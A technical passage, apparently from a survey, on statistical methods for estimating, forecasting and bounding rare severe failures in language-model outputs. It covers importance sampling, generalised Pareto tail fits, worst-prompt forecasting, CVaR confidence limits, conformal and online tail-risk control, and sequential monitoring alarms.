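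| Prioritised repeated evaluation | Queries only | A list of failing prompts, without a rate |

The version of importance sampling that Angell and colleagues used also alters the model itself, so it requires the model's weights, which a developer has but an outside evaluator working through an API usually doesn't. Importance sampling estimates how often the model's random choices lead to a failure on a fixed prompt, while RareTrap varies the prompt and, for open-weight models, always takes the most likely response. A team that needs a failure rate over real traffic has to apply importance sampling to a representative set of prompts and average the results.

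The policy keeps changing during training, but a sampling plan based on the reference checkpoint targets that checkpoint's failures. Suppose a later checkpoint starts to fail on 0.2% of prompts unrelated to medication. An ordinary batch of 500 contains 475 such prompts and has a 61% chance of including at least one new failure. The chance falls to 39% for the half-and-half batch and to zero for a batch made up entirely of medication questions. The plan with the lowest variance also may not be the fastest way to decide whether to accept an update. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) shows that Neyman allocation can put too little effort into the prompts that delay the decision.

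A sensible compromise is to keep an ordinary batch at every checkpoint and use only the additional budget for targeted sampling. The ordinary batch can catch new kinds of failure if they are common enough, while the targeted batch gives a more precise rate for known kinds. If the ordinary batch reveals a new kind, the team can add it to the targeted plan and rescore the reference checkpoint under the updated plan, so that the two checkpoints' rates remain comparable.

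## Extrapolating from moderately bad scores

Extrapolation estimates how often severe outcomes occur from the moderately bad ones in an ordinary batch, so it avoids the extra queries that targeted sampling needs. A batch of 1,000 responses may contain no severe outcomes, but its fifty lowest scores can still be used for the estimate. Suppose a reward model scores 5% of responses below 0, 2.5% below −1 and 1.25% below −2. If the share keeps halving with each point, about 0.04% of responses will score below −7, even if none in the batch do.

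Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, provides a method for making this guess. It relies on a theorem that the far tails of very different distributions have nearly the same form.

### The generalised Pareto fit

Choose a threshold u low enough that only a small share of scores fall below it, and calculate how far each of those scores falls short of u. The Pickands-Balkema-de Haan theorem covers all the common continuous distributions. If u is far enough into the tail, the shortfalls approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution, in which

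P(shortfall > y) = (1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ has the same units as the score. The shape ξ (xi) controls how quickly lower scores become rarer. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes exp(−y/σ), and each further point down cuts the number of scores by the same factor, as in the halving example. When ξ is positive, the tail is heavy, so very low scores become rarer more slowly than when ξ = 0. The variance of the scores is infinite when ξ ≥ 1/2, and the CVaR is infinite when ξ ≥ 1. When ξ is negative, no score can fall more than σ/|ξ| below the threshold.

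Software finds the σ and ξ that make the observed shortfalls most probable. Let p be the share of the batch below u, and s = p/α. For any tail level α smaller than p, and with ξ below 1,

q(α) = u − (σ/ξ) × (s^ξ − 1)

CVaR(α) = q(α) − (σ + ξ × (u − q(α))) / (1 − ξ)

When ξ = 0, these become q(α) = u − σ ln s and CVaR(α) = q(α) − σ. The CVaR formula works because the shortfalls below any lower threshold also follow a generalised Pareto distribution with the same shape ξ. The scale grows by ξ for each point the threshold drops, and the average shortfall is the scale divided by 1 − ξ. As *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) points out, σ and ξ don't depend on α, so one fit gives the CVaR at every tail level beyond the threshold.

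Suppose 50 of 1,000 responses score below 0, and the fit gives σ = 1 and ξ = 0.2. For the worst 0.1%, s is 0.05 / 0.001 = 50, and 50^0.2 is 2.19. The estimated quantile is then −(1/0.2) × 1.19 = −5.9, and the estimated CVaR is −5.9 − 2.19 / 0.8 = −8.7. Without the fit, the only estimate of the 0.1% CVaR would be the lowest score in the batch. If a score below −10 marks a severe outcome, its estimated rate is 0.05 × (1 + 0.2 × 10)^(−5), or about one in 4,900. At that rate, a batch of 1,000 would contain no severe outcomes 81% of the time.

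These answers depend heavily on ξ, as the same calculation with other shapes shows.

| Shape ξ | 0.1% quantile | 0.1% CVaR | Rate of scores below −10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | −2.7 | −3.1 | Never |
| 0 | −3.9 | −4.9 | 1 in 440,000 |
| 0.2 | −5.9 | −8.7 | 1 in 4,900 |
| 0.5 | −12.1 | −26.3 | 1 in 720 |

For large samples, the standard error of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of scores below the threshold. With k = 50 and ξ = 0.2, the standard error is 0.17, so a 95% interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.53 and includes three of the table's four rows. Keeping σ at 1 in the table exaggerates the uncertainty somewhat, since a fit with a higher ξ usually has a lower σ. Even so, fifty scores are too few to distinguish a severe outcome that happens once in a thousand responses from one that practically never happens.

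Raising the threshold toward the middle of the distribution leaves more scores to fit. But the theorem only describes the limit far out in the tail, and a threshold that is too high includes ordinary answers whose scores follow a different pattern.

### Simulated gains over plain averaging

In *Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR*, Troop, Godin and Yu (2019) tested whether the fit gives better CVaR estimates than averaging the worst observations. They simulated costs from the generalised Pareto, lognormal and Weibull families, drawing 5,000 per run and estimating the CVaR of the worst 0.1% after each draw. Even a complete run has only five costs in that tail. To choose the threshold automatically, they tested the fit at 50 candidates between the worst 30% and the worst 0.1%, then applied a stopping rule to the results.

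For most of the parameter settings Troop and colleagues tried in all three families, the fit usually had larger errors than plain averaging early in a run and smaller errors later. The lognormal and Weibull results are the more useful evidence because the tails of those distributions only approximately follow the fitted one. This biases the fit, but the reduction in variance more than made up for the bias. The early errors came partly from dividing by 1 − ξ in the CVaR formula, which makes the estimate extremely large when ξ is close to 1. Troop and colleagues discarded any threshold that gave a ξ above 0.9. When they used the estimates to pick the least risky of five options, plain averaging again did better at first and worse later.

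Troop, Godin and Yu (2021) followed up with *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, which concentrated on heavy tails and left light tails for later work. They added a correction for the bias and estimated the CVaR of the worst 0.2% from samples of 5,000 to 50,000 observations. The corrected fit had the lowest error in every simulation except a few with 5,000 observations. The uncorrected fit did badly on two distributions whose tails approach the Pareto form slowly. For one of these, the corrected method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true CVaR only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 observations. Troop and colleagues expect the largest gains when the tail is heavy and the tail level is extreme.

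This is fairly good evidence for a team with many thousands of continuous scores. But an evaluation batch of 500 or 1,000 may well be small enough to fall in the range where plain averaging was more accurate.

### Forecasting the worst prompt

A pass-or-fail judge gives no moderately bad scores, but the chance of failure still varies continuously from prompt to prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance the elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* and base their forecast on it. If a prompt leads to a harmful response once in 1,000 tries, a single response will almost always look safe, but the prompt is still more worrying than one that does so once in a million tries.

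1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each of m test prompts, and convert it to ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
2. Take the ten prompts with the highest ψ. For each, record the share of test prompts that are at least as bad.
3. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b.
4. For a deployment of n prompts, extend the line to a share of 1/n, which gives ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back to a probability.

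A straight line here means that the tail of ψ has ξ = 0, so Jones and colleagues assume the tail's shape instead of estimating it.

Suppose the worst 1% of test prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the worst 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. Going ten times further into the tail divides the exponent by 1.5, and a straight-line extrapolation assumes that each further tenfold step does the same. The forecast probability is therefore 10^(−2.67), or 0.2%, for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10^(−1.78), or 1.7%, for the worst in 100,000.

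To check such forecasts, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then calculated how likely four Claude models were to respond to each prompt with one particular harmful sentence. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time. This rose to 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000.

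The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, so the forecasts that were off by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 test prompts to 1.3 with 1,000. A bell curve fitted to all the ψ values did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the line through the ten worst prompts. This supports fitting the tail separately from the ordinary cases.

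The probability of one fixed sentence is quick to compute, but a model can reveal the same information in many other ways. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 responses per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude and were right in 75% of cases about whether the worst prompt's probability would exceed 50%. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues instead used importance sampling to estimate the probability of any harmful response. They used these estimates from 30% of a set of reworded requests to predict the worst cases in the other 70%.

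### Prompts missing from the batch

The forecast assumes that the line stays straight up to deployment scale, and that the test prompts include the kinds that cause the worst failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on real user messages from WildChat that the dataset marks as toxic. The behaviour was starting a response with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude below the highest probability among 2,050 other prompts.

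If the tail is heavier than a straight line, a generalised Pareto fit can help because its shape can adapt, but it can't help when a whole kind of prompt is missing. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret and 0.32% of the prompts are attacks optimised by computer. About 87% of test sets of 44 prompts contain none of these attacks, while about 94% of deployments of 891 prompts contain at least one. When a test set has no attacks, fitting a curve to its scores can't show how the model responds to them. A team whose batch included no medication questions would have the same problem.

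When neither problem arises, the forecast tends to be too high. The worst of m test prompts is usually further into the tail than the method assumes, so the line is too steep. This may be why Jones and colleagues saw more overestimates than underestimates. But this upward bias is not a reliable safety margin, because a kind of prompt missing from the test set can cause an underestimate many times larger.

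Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model so that its tail is easier to forecast. On the WildChat prompts, this reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 with very little change to the model. The training requires scores for a set of prompts as large as the simulated deployment, so it is worthwhile only if the team will later make many forecasts from small sets.

### Zhou's five gates

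*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against tail fits on language-model scores. Zhou asked whether two models with the same mean and the same CVaR can still differ in ξ. Four open-weight models each completed up to 30,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, and the Detoxify classifier scored each completion's toxicity from 0 to 1. Higher scores are worse, so the bad tail is at the top of the scale.

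Before the full run, Zhou fixed five gates that a pair of models has to pass.

1. **Equal means.** The 95% interval for the difference in means must lie entirely within a small tolerance. It isn't enough that a test finds no difference, because a small sample rarely finds one.
2. **Equal CVaRs.** The same rule applies to the average of the worst 10%. Without these two gates, a difference in ξ might only repeat what the simpler statistics already show.
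3. **Enough data.** Each model needs at least 500 exceedances, meaning completions beyond the threshold.
4. **Good fit.** The Anderson-Darling test, which compares the observed exceedances with the fitted curve, must not reject the generalised Pareto distribution at the 5% level.
5. **Stability.** Moving the threshold by two percentage points in either direction must change ξ by less than 0.05.

A pair that passes all five counts as different in shape if the 95% intervals for ξ don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

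A pilot with 2,000 prompts shows why the third gate is needed. Zhou compared Qwen2.5-3B with the same model with random noise added to its inputs. The pilot's estimates of ξ were 0.69 and 0.97, a difference of 0.28. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, a difference of 0.009. The pilot had only 100 exceedances per version, so by the formula above the standard error of the difference was about 0.26, almost as large as the difference itself.

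The fitted curve passed the goodness-of-fit test in every pilot condition, with p-values between 0.61 and 0.86. Passing only means that the data are compatible with the curve, and 100 points are compatible with many curves. For the unmodified Qwen model, for example, the 95% interval for ξ ran from 0.24 to 1.00. The test also can't assess the fit beyond the most extreme observation, where extrapolation takes place.

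For a standard test with 80% power to detect a difference Δ in shape, each model needs about

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + ξ)² / Δ²

exceedances. With Δ = 0.10 and ξ near 0, this is about 1,570. If the threshold marks off the worst 5%, that takes some 31,400 prompts, and detecting a difference of 0.05 takes four times as many. Zhou's own rule is stricter than the standard test. In simulations with about 1,500 exceedances per model, it found a true difference of 0.15 about 90% of the time but one of 0.10 less than half the time.

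### False heavy tails from a bounded score

With a larger sample, the estimates of ξ were more precise but still misleading. At 30,000 prompts, they ranged from about 0.9 to 1.2 across the four models, implying extremely heavy tails. Mistral Nemo's estimate was 1.21, which implies an infinite CVaR for a quantity that can't exceed 1. At this sample size, the test rejected the fit for three of the four models, but still not for Qwen (p = 0.08).

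Most completions had toxicities far below 1. In the pilot, Qwen's worst 10% averaged 0.02. Values that low can increase many times over before reaching the limit of 1, as they do in a heavy tail. Further out, completions cluster just below 1. Among Mistral Nemo's worst 1%, 14% had a toxicity above 0.9, and a fit to that group gave a ξ of −1.01. The same model therefore appeared to have either an extremely heavy tail or a sharply limited one, depending on the threshold.

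Zhou's remedy was the logit transform, ln(t/(1 − t)), which removes the limit by stretching the ends of the scale. Toxicities of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 become 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. For the worst 1% on the new scale, all four fits passed the test and ξ ranged from −0.18 to almost 0, so the tails were no longer heavy. Each fit has only 300 exceedances, fewer than Zhou's third gate requires, and each ξ is uncertain by about ±0.1, but that still rules out a value near 1. ξ therefore depends on the scoring scale as much as on the model, since changing the scale alone can make a heavy tail light.

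On the transformed scale, with the threshold at the worst 3%, Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B passed the first four gates, and their estimates differed by 0.139 with intervals that didn't overlap. But Qwen failed the fifth gate, because its estimate moved by more than the tolerance at the worst 5% and the worst 1%. Someone who had looked only at the 3% threshold could have published the difference as a finding.

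None of the six pairs of models passed every check. Zhou also measured the average improbability of each completion's words according to a language model. That measure has no upper limit, but the fit test still rejected every model. The extreme completions were pieces of code, boilerplate and stray markers, so the tail was a mixture of different kinds of text.

The study is better evidence against careless claims about shape than against extrapolation in general. Only one pair had equal means and CVaRs, and its shapes differed by 0.095, just under the minimum. Zhou acknowledges that the gates have not yet let through a true difference on real data. The stability gate may be too strict for this sample size. If two models had perfect generalised Pareto tails with ξ = 0, and the threshold were at the worst 3% of 30,000 completions, the pair would fail the gate by chance about half the time,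 according to a large-sample approximation.

### When extrapolation is defensible

A tail fit is reasonable for a continuous score that has no nearby limit, or whose limit has been removed by a transform. The fit needs several hundred scores beyond the threshold, and its estimate should change little when the threshold moves. The level being estimated should also be close to the observed data. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for up to 900 times as many prompts as they had measured, and nobody has checked a forecast for a billion prompts.

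A team with a large pool of scores can use it to test the method. With 30,000 scores, for example, it can fit the tail of a random sample of 1,000, forecast the 0.1% quantile, and compare the forecast with the thirtieth-lowest score in the pool. Repeating this with other random samples shows how far off the forecasts typically are. The test can't account for kinds of prompts that are missing from the whole pool. Such prompts can only add failures, so a forecast of no severe outcomes is weak reassurance, but a forecast of frequent ones is still a good reason to investigate.

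Extrapolation is poorly suited to integer judge scores. In the original batch of 1,000, the hundred lowest scores take only three values, 1, 4 and 6, and many different curves fit three points equally well. The scale also stops at 1, so we can forecast only the rate of 1s, not a lower score. If many answers score 1, they pile up at the limit as the toxicities did.

The probability-weighted mean of a judge's possible scores is finer-grained, but it still lies between 1 and 10 and would need a transform like Zhou's. It also mixes severity with the judge's uncertainty, because a mean of 3 may reflect a confident 3 or an even split between 1 and 5. A tail shape fitted on one rating scale may not hold on another. In *Same Judgement, Different Scores*, changing the scale moved 14.2% of individual scores by more than 10 points out of 100.

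Extrapolating each prompt's probability of failure, as Jones and colleagues do, is better when the judge is coarse. The judge that Angell and colleagues used returns only five distinct values, yet the failure probabilities based on it vary over many orders of magnitude. This method requires sampling each prompt repeatedly. Fitting the line requires ten prompts with a failure rate above zero, and when 100 responses per prompt didn't produce ten, Jones and colleagues sampled 500.

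## Alarms and limits with a known error rate

Targeted sampling and tail fits can improve an estimate, but neither supports a guarantee such as "with 95% confidence, the worst 5% of outputs average at least 3". Such a guarantee has to hold for every possible distribution of scores, including those whose worst outputs happen to be missing from the batch. A team needs a lower limit on a policy's CVaR to certify the policy and an upper limit to raise an alarm, because the alarm should sound only when the tail is clearly below an agreed floor.

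### A lower limit on CVaR

The simplest method compares the share of the batch that scores x or less with the share of all the policy's outputs that do. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality limits how far the true share can exceed the batch's share. If the n scores are independent, then with probability at least 1 − δ the excess is at most

ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2n))

at every x simultaneously. For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05, and ε is 5.5 percentage points with 500 scores and 1.7 with 5,000.

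In the worst distribution that this allows, a fraction ε of the outputs has moved from the top of the batch to the lowest score on the scale, m. The CVaR of that distribution is the lower limit:

CVaR(α) ≥ (ε/α) × m + (1 − ε/α) × C(α − ε)

Here C(α − ε) is the batch's own CVaR at the smaller tail level. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (Pariente and Indelman, 2025) derives this formula for losses. If ε is at least as large as α, the outputs at m fill the whole tail and the limit is m.

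If the policy from the running example is scored from 0 to 10 and each batch contains exactly the policy's proportions, the 5% CVaR is 5.08. With 500 scores, ε is larger than 0.05, so the lower limit is 0, and it would still be 0 if all 500 answers had scored 10. With 5,000 scores, zeros fill 35% of the tail and the worst 3.3% of the batch, which averages 4.59, fills the rest, so the lower limit is 3.00. The matching upper limit drops the worst 1.7% of the batch and averages the next 5%, which gives 5.89.

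The limit is loose because DKW uses the same margin of error across the whole distribution. In a batch of 500, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points for a true share of 50% but only 0.2 points for a true share of 0.2%. A margin of 5.5 points suits the middle of the distribution but is far too wide in the tail.

Whole-number scores allow a simple improvement because there are only ten cutoffs to consider, from "0 or less" to "9 or less". For each cutoff, a team can compute an exact binomial upper limit on the share of scores at or below it, with a 0.5% chance of error. All ten limits then hold together with at least 95% confidence, and the worst distribution that satisfies them gives a lower limit on CVaR.

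| Lower limit on the 5% CVaR | 500 scores | 5,000 scores |
|---|---|---|
| DKW | 0 | 3.0 |
| Ten binomial limits | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Large-sample standard error | 4.6 | 4.9 |

The last row subtracts 1.64 standard errors from 5.08. This gives the tightest limit, but its 95% confidence level is only approximate, and it is least reliable when the batch contains few severe outcomes.

### Small tail levels and unbounded scores

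Thomas and Learned-Miller published the DKW limit in 2019, written as a sum over the sorted scores, and Pariente and Indelman show that the two forms agree. It improved on a bound that Brown proved in 2007 for continuous distributions. On a 0-to-10 scale, Brown's lower limit is the batch CVaR minus

10 × √(5 ln(3/δ) / (αn))

At α = 0.05, this margin is 9.0 points with 500 scores and 2.9 points with 5,000, so a batch CVaR of 5.08 would give a limit of about 2.2 with 5,000 scores.

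Moving from the worst 5% to the worst 1% takes five times as many scores for the same margin in Brown's formula, because α multiplies n, and 25 times as many in the DKW limit, because ε has to shrink in proportion to α. Getting any DKW limit above the bottom of the scale takes 600 scores at α = 0.05 and 15,000 at α = 0.01. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (Mhammedi, Guedj and Williamson, 2020) accordingly describes the dependence on α in Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound as suboptimal, though it calls the bound's performance on data very sharp.

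Their own bound has a better dependence on α, and its margin shrinks when the tail is good. For 5,000 perfect scores, it gives a lower limit of 8.6, compared with 6.5 for DKW. For the running example, however, its constants are so large that it is uninformative even with 5,000 scores.

Converting losses to scores also swaps the two margins in Brown's bound. The upper limit on losses has the wider margin, with α outside the square root, so after the conversion the lower limit on scores has it. *Optimal Thompson Sampling strategies for support-aware CVaR bandits* (2020) reports that Tamkin and colleagues overlooked this when they designed an algorithm for choosing between risky options. The resulting performance guarantee contradicted a proven limit on what any algorithm can achieve.

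All these lower limits require a lowest possible score, which many reward models lack. Kolla and colleagues tried to replace it with an assumption about how quickly extreme scores become rarer, but their 2018 result is of little use here because it limits only the chance that the estimated CVaR of the scores is too low, and certification requires protection against an estimate that is too high. Its condition for scores with bell-curve-like tails is also impossible to meet. At α = 0.05, the quantile must lie more than 2.45σ below the mean, where σ measures the spread, but the definition of this class of distributions implies that it lies at most 2.45σ below.

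Mhammedi and colleagues give bounds with explicit constants for unbounded scores, but these require an assumption about the tail. A team can avoid the assumption by fixing a floor in advance and raising every lower score to it. The limit then applies to the CVaR of the adjusted scores, which does not depend on how far below the floor an output fell.

### Quantile Risk Control and Prompt Risk Control

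*Quantile Risk Control* (Snell, Zollo and colleagues, 2022) gives a general method for setting such limits. The method first bounds the whole distribution of losses, then uses that result to bound any weighted average of quantiles, including the mean, a single quantile and CVaR. A team can therefore cover all of these measures with one calculation and add another later without weakening the guarantee.

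Snell and colleagues replace the DKW band with one based on the Berk-Jones statistic. If ties are impossible, the share of the policy's outputs that score below the i-th lowest score in a batch follows the same known distribution for every policy. The Berk-Jones band is built from this distribution, with a separate margin at each score, so it is narrower in the tails. They also devise a truncated version, which ignores the part of the distribution that CVaR doesn't use.

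The team can use the same method to choose between candidates. With 20 candidates, it divides the 5% chance of error by 20, so that all the bounds hold at once and it can safely pick the best. This loosens the bounds. In the example with 5,000 scores, the DKW lower limit falls from 3.0 to 2.1. *Prompt Risk Control* (2023) applies this idea to the instructions given to a language model. It bounds the chosen risk measure for each candidate instruction, using the distribution of that instruction's losses on a validation set.

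### Conformal tail risk control

The bounds so far describe a policy without changing what it does. In *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, Chen and colleagues filter the outputs until the tail meets a limit. They treat human harm ratings, where higher is worse, as the truth. Because people can't rate every response in deployment, a machine scorer does the filtering, and a set of human ratings determines how strict it has to be.

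1. Sample prompts from the population of interest and generate several responses to each. Have people rate the harm of every response, and score the same responses with the machine.
2. For each possible cutoff, keep only the responses whose machine harm score is below it. For each prompt, record the worst human rating among the kept responses. If none remain, the model declines to answer and the harm is 0.
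3. Compute the CVaR of these worst ratings across prompts and add a margin of error.
4. Start with the strictest cutoff and loosen it for as long as the CVaR plus its margin stays within the limit.
5. In deployment, return only responses whose machine score is below the chosen cutoff.

Raising the cutoff can only add responses, so the worst rating for a prompt never falls. The calculation uses the worst kept response, so the system can return any of the kept responses. The guarantee holds even if the machine scorer disagrees badly with people. Poor agreement leads to a stricter cutoff, so the model has to generate more responses before one passes.

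The proof does not fully cover the way of deploying the method that takes the least computation, which Chen and colleagues describe as sampling until a response passes. In the proof, a prompt counts as harmless if none of its candidates pass. A system that samples more than the number of candidates used in the proof may eventually answer such a prompt, and its answer may be harmful.

They tested the method on 10,000 prompts, with 40 responses to each from Llama 2 7B before filtering. The toxicity classifier Detoxify replaced human raters, and versions of it retrained on a biased sample served as the machine scorer. The rank correlation between the two ranged from 0.57 to 0.78. They chose cutoffs on 60% of the prompts and tested them on the rest, for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% and for harm limits between 0.15 and 0.35.

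They compared three ways of computing the margin in the third step: the large-sample standard error, DKW and Berk-Jones. All three kept the average CVaR on the test prompts within the limit. The standard-error version came closest to the limit and needed the fewest responses, and its advantage was greatest for the most extreme tail. Berk-Jones did better than DKW. A scorer that agreed more closely with the stand-in ratings also reduced the number of responses needed.

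This is good evidence that the method works with plenty of data, but weak evidence for the exact confidence level, because the standard-error and DKW versions ran only 15 times and Berk-Jones three times. The calibration set was large, with 6,000 prompts and up to 32 rated responses to each. The theorem for the standard-error version holds only as the number of prompts grows without limit, despite the finite-sample guarantees promised in the paper's introduction.

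*Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control* (Shi, Xi and colleagues, 2026) tested the same approaches with only 200 calibration examples, using image and text classifiers rather than chatbots and repeating each experiment 1,000 times. The standard-error version kept CVaR within the limit in only about 84% of runs, short of the required confidence. Berk-Jones kept it within the limit in every run but was far too cautious. On a task of listing the objects in a photograph, Berk-Jones listed 6.8 objects on average, while the paper's own method listed 3.3 and kept within the limit in 96% of runs.

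This method bounds the CVaR of the next batch instead of the policy's true CVaR. The sorted calibration losses divide the scale into bins, and each new loss falls into one of them. If both sets of losses come from the same source, every possible set of bin counts for the new losses is equally likely. For example, two calibration losses make three bins, and two new losses can fill them in six ways, each with probability 1/6. The method draws many sets of counts at random, treats each new loss as the worst value in its bin, and computes the CVaR for each draw. The bound is the 95th percentile of these CVaRs. With a few hundred human ratings, this method looks better than either the standard error or Berk-Jones.

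### Online control when the data shift

Conformal tail risk control assumes that prompts in deployment resemble those in the calibration set. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarially Robust Control of Conditional Value-at-Risk Via Rockafellar-Uryasev Conformal Inference*, remove this assumption by adjusting the cutoff after every response. Suppose the aim is to keep the average harm of the worst 15% of responses at or below 0.1, with harm between 0 and 1. The controller tracks a threshold c and, after each response, computes the Rockafellar-Uryasev expression for losses:

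s = c + (harm − c)₊ / 0.15

It then changes the cutoff by −0.05 × (s − 0.1). When c is 0.05, a harmless response raises the cutoff by 0.0025, while a response with a harm of 0.5 lowers it by 0.1475, which undoes the loosening from 59 harmless responses. The controller also updates c to roughly the value that would have minimized the total of s so far.

After T responses, the CVaR of all harms so far, pooled together, is guaranteed to be at most the limit plus a constant divided by √T. This holds for any sequence of harms, even if an adversary sees each cutoff before choosing the next prompt. The guarantee doesn't cover any particular day or group of users. Suppose 1,500 of 100,000 responses have the maximum harm of 1 and the rest have none. The worst 15% are 15,000 responses, so their average harm is 0.1, even if all 1,500 harmful responses occur on the same afternoon.

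The constant is also large. With the step size above, the proof guarantees an excess over the limit below 0.1 only after about 25,000 responses, or about 1.3 million for the worst 5%. The method did better than this in a toxicity test with Llama 3.2 3B, where the CVaR settled near the limit of 0.1 whether the toxicity of the responses was stable, rose steadily or jumped erratically. A fixed cutoff that Chen and colleagues calibrated on the first 1,000 samples was much stricter than necessary.

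The controller needs to receive the true harm of each response soon after returning it. In the experiment, Detoxify again supplied this number. A chatbot operator would need a trusted rating for every answer, which an automatic judge could realistically provide but human raters could not.

### False alarms from repeated checks

A monitoring team tests many checkpoints, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent and the policy never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm after k tests is 1 − 0.95ᵏ, which is 40% after 10 tests, 64% after 20 and 92% after 50. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, points out that a team testing daily at this level for a year will almost certainly see false alarms.

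Tests that compare every checkpoint with the same reference batch are correlated. If the batches are equally large and the errors are normally distributed, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 checks is about 34%, compared with 64% for independent tests. But the false alarms cluster, because if the reference batch scores too well by chance, every later checkpoint looks worse by comparison.

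The standard correction divides the 5% by the number of checks. With 20 checks, each test uses a level of 0.25%, and the batches have to be about 2.2 times as large to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same change. The team also has to know the number of checks in advance. For open-ended monitoring, *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2022) considers levels that shrink with each check so that their total never exceeds 5%. One such schedule allows 3% for the first check but less than 0.01% for the twentieth. The paper shows that these corrections waste data because they ignore the overlap between successive tests.

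Their alternative is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value simultaneously with 95% confidence, however long the series continues. The team can look after every response and stop whenever it likes. One way to construct such a sequence treats monitoring as a series of bets. Suppose the team wants an alarm if the rate of severe outcomes exceeds 0.2%. It starts with an imaginary stake of 1, doubles it after each severe outcome, and multiplies it by 0.998 after every other response. If the true rate is 0.2%, the average multiplier is

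0.002 × 2 + 0.998 × 0.998 ≈ 1

so the bets are fair, and at lower rates they lose money on average. (The exact multiplier for an ordinary response is 0.996 / 0.998.) A result known as Ville's inequality says that a stake that doesn't grow on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. An alarm at 20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of ever being false.

If the rate doubles to 0.4%, this alarm needs roughly 6,000 responses for an 80% chance of going off. The single test described earlier needed about 4,500, but it allowed only one look at the data. The delay is mainly a problem for small changes, because a fivefold increase triggers the alarm after about 700 responses on average, without waiting for a full batch.

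Podkopaev and Ramdas use the same principle to compare a deployed model with a reference sample. They compute an upper limit on the average loss in the reference sample and a lower limit, valid at all times, on the average loss since deployment. The alarm sounds when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. In one experiment, they trained an image classifier on handwritten digits and set the tolerance at a 10-percentage-point rise in the error rate. Clean images raised no alarm. The only distortion they tried that consistently raised one was moving the digits within the image, which people would probably consider the mildest.

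Their limits apply to averages of bounded losses, not directly to CVaR, but the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula can bound CVaR using such an average. The team fixes a threshold η in advance, such as the reference checkpoint's 5% quantile, and tracks the average shortfall below it. If U is a continuously valid upper limit on that average, then η − U/α is a continuously valid lower limit on CVaR. An alarm on the average shortfall shows that scores below η have become more common or fallen further below it, but doesn't show exactly how much CVaR has fallen.

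Farran built a monitor that needs no reference sample. It ranks each new value among all the earlier ones and bets that the ranks will stop being evenly spread. Across 10,000 simulated streams of a model's prediction errors, each with a change after 2,500 observations, it raised a false alarm in 3.8% and detected the change in all the others. Its average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change, 189 for a gradual one and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the data. ADWIN, a popular detector, had average delays of 27, 27 and 115 observations and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of streams, but its guarantee doesn't cover indefinite monitoring.

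Part of the delay comes from not knowing when a change will happen. Farran's monitor divides its initial stake among all possible starting times, with less for later ones. To trigger the alarm alone, a bet starting at observation 2,500 would have to multiply its stake by 125 million, while a bet with the full initial stake would have to multiply it by 20. The monitor also reacts to improvements, so a team that used it on judge scores would have to check which way the scores had moved.

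Reusing the same prompts at every checkpoint can invalidate these guarantees. If the batch always begins with the hardest prompts, the stake may reach 20 early in the batch even though the average rate is 0.2%. Drawing prompts at random with replacement from the fixed set solves this, but the guarantee then covers only that set.

### Changes in the prompt mix or the judge

Suppose the share of medication questions in the earlier example rises from 5% to 10% while the policy stays the same. The overall rate of severe outcomes doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%. A lower limit on CVaR computed from an old batch no longer applies, because it describes the old mix of prompts. Conformal tail risk control loses its guarantee for the same reason. Chen and colleagues suggest reweighting the calibration data to match the new mix but leave this to future work, and reweighting can't help with kinds of prompts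 that are missing from the calibration set.

Online control keeps its guarantee because it makes no assumption about where the prompts come from. Podkopaev and Ramdas's alarm also remains valid as a statement about average loss, even if the mix of prompts drifts gradually. An alarm here would be correct, because users are receiving more severe outcomes, but a team would be wrong to blame the latest training update. Scoring the reference checkpoint on the new prompts would show whether the prompts or the update caused the increase.

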